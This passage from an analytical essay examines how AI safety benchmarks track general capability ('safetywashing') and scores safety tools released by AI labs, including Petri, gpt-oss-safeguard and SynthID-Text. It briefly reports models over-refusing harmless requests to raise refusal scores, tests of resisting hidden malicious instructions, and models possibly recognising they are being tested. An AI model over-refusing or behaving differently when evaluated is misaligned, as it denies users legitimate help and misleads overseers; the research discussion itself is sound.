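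### Safetywashing

Critics call it safetywashing when a company passes off other work as safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues defined the term more precisely as mistaking a technique for safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other properties. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability or training compute, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The causes they named were public relations, researchers' need for grants, and a habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety research.

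Even the choice of formula can determine whether a result tracks capability. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent of them are correct. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 0.96. The root-mean-square calibration error leaves accuracy out, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.20. By reporting a new model's Brier score, a company could make an ordinary gain in accuracy look like better calibration.

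But the charge doesn't apply to every safety benchmark. More capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy and hazardous knowledge, and somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, so a company couldn't improve those scores just by training a larger model.

The models in that study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now old, but later tests have found similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of them for its main comparisons. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. More capable models did worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released later.

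One example is BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their reasoning scores than to their scores on other bias tests.

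Refusal tests were an exception to this pattern. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a developer can raise its refusal score by making its model too cautious. A leader that shares tests for both kinds of request makes this easier to spot.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a cruder problem in tests for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7 percent of them are. The main score is F1, the measure that OpenAI and Qwen used for their classifiers. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

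A developer could also choose the test that makes its model look best. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranked best of 18 models on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but second to last at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. It may have done well on the first test partly because it lacked the skill to complete the tasks. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test, and a strong correlation among seven models disappeared when they looked at all 18, so there is reason to be cautious about small studies like this one.

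Tests that track capability have a reasonable defence. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and customers benefit from fewer errors whatever the reason. But greater capability can increase other risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is far better than GPT-2 by ordinary measures but might help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do.

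The danger of sharing tools is that a leader may publish a test that favours large models, come first on it, and lead challengers to conclude that they need more computing power. Nobody appears to have published a correlation between capability and Petri scores, and Desai and colleagues covered only single prompts. Some very capable models did badly in Petri's first study, so capability alone didn't determine the scores, though it may raise them by helping a model recognise that it is being tested.

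### Five signs of a useful gift

A company's motives are hard to observe, but outsiders can look for these signs in its conduct:

- The leader uses the tool itself. It then suffers from the tool's faults and has a reason to fix them.
- It pays for upkeep, so that the tool stays useful after the announcement.
- It gives up control, so that it can't withdraw the tool or change it to suit its own models.
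- It shares something that is costly to share. Interpretability research was cheap to publish while it had no commercial value. Amodei said in early 2025 that such value was just coming into view, so continued publication would be stronger evidence of generosity.
- It reports uptake, including disappointing figures. A leader that wants challengers to use a tool has reason to find out whether they do.

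The table scores three releases, with 2 for clear public evidence, 1 for partial evidence and 0 for little or none. A zero doesn't prove that the leader did nothing.

| Sign | Petri | gpt-oss-safeguard | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it itself | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pays for upkeep | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives up control | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shares something costly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports uptake | 1 | 0 | 0 |
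| Total out of 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Petri fully meets the criteria for use and control, since Anthropic relies on it and has handed it to Meridian Labs. Anthropic released two major updates within about seven months of Petri's launch, but neither organisation seems to have said who pays for the work now. A company can also hand over a tool to stop paying for it, so a published budget would make the handover more convincing. Sharing Petri puts Anthropic at some disadvantage, since competitors can use it to criticise Claude or train their models on its scenarios. Anthropic has named the UK institute as a user but has given no overall usage figures.

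OpenAI gets one point for use because it runs a more accurate in-house version of gpt-oss-safeguard. It promised to keep improving the free model with ROOST and later published policies for services with teenage users, though it doesn't appear to have released a newer version of the model. It gets one point for control because any successor depends on OpenAI. It gave away trained models that were expensive to make, but kept the best version for itself. It named early testers, but that doesn't show who adopted the tool.

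Google marks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text. Adopters choose their own keys, but Google keeps control of its own detector. Google gives up little by sharing the method, because it doesn't help a rival build a better model and Google's keys stay secret. Google has named partners that use SynthID for images, video or sound, but it doesn't seem to report who uses the text version.

Another reader might change several of these scores by a point, and three such changes could erase Petri's lead. None of the releases gets full marks for sharing something costly. The leaders' classifiers for weapons and cyberattacks would be the clearest candidates, but the leaders have kept them private, though there are also security reasons to do so.

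### Leader gain and challenger uptake

The next table compares evidence of a leader's gain with evidence that challengers use what the leader released. Nobody has published the size of these gains in money, so the rows separate documented gains from those that are only plausible. The right-hand column counts any public use by a challenger, even if it didn't delay or change a launch.

| | No public case of a challenger using it | A challenger uses it publicly |
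|---|---|---|
| Documented gain to the leader | Petri; gpt-oss-safeguard | SynthID for images and sound |
| Plausible gain, little evidence | Gemma Scope; SynthID-Text | MLE-Bench |

The makers of Petri and gpt-oss-safeguard have benefited from outsiders' work on the tools, but no challenger has publicly described using either in a release. By contrast, ElevenLabs and Kakao have adopted SynthID for images and sound, though the European marking duty may explain ElevenLabs' decision. Google gains because its detector can recognise partners' content as well as its own, which makes SynthID more likely to become a common standard.

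There is no public evidence that Gemma Scope attracted interpretability researchers to Google DeepMind, though it may have. SynthID-Text is in the same cell because its best-known outside adopter, Anthropic, is also a leader.

MLE-Bench is on the right only because of Meta. It's doubtful that Meta counts as a challenger, and it would probably have tested its model's AI research skill anyway. OpenAI may have gained influence over how others measure that skill, but it doesn't appear to have claimed this.

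The entries on the left are provisional. If Mistral or Cohere published Petri results with its next model, Petri would move to the right. Anthropic's gain would probably also grow, because another company would be judging its models by a test Anthropic designed.
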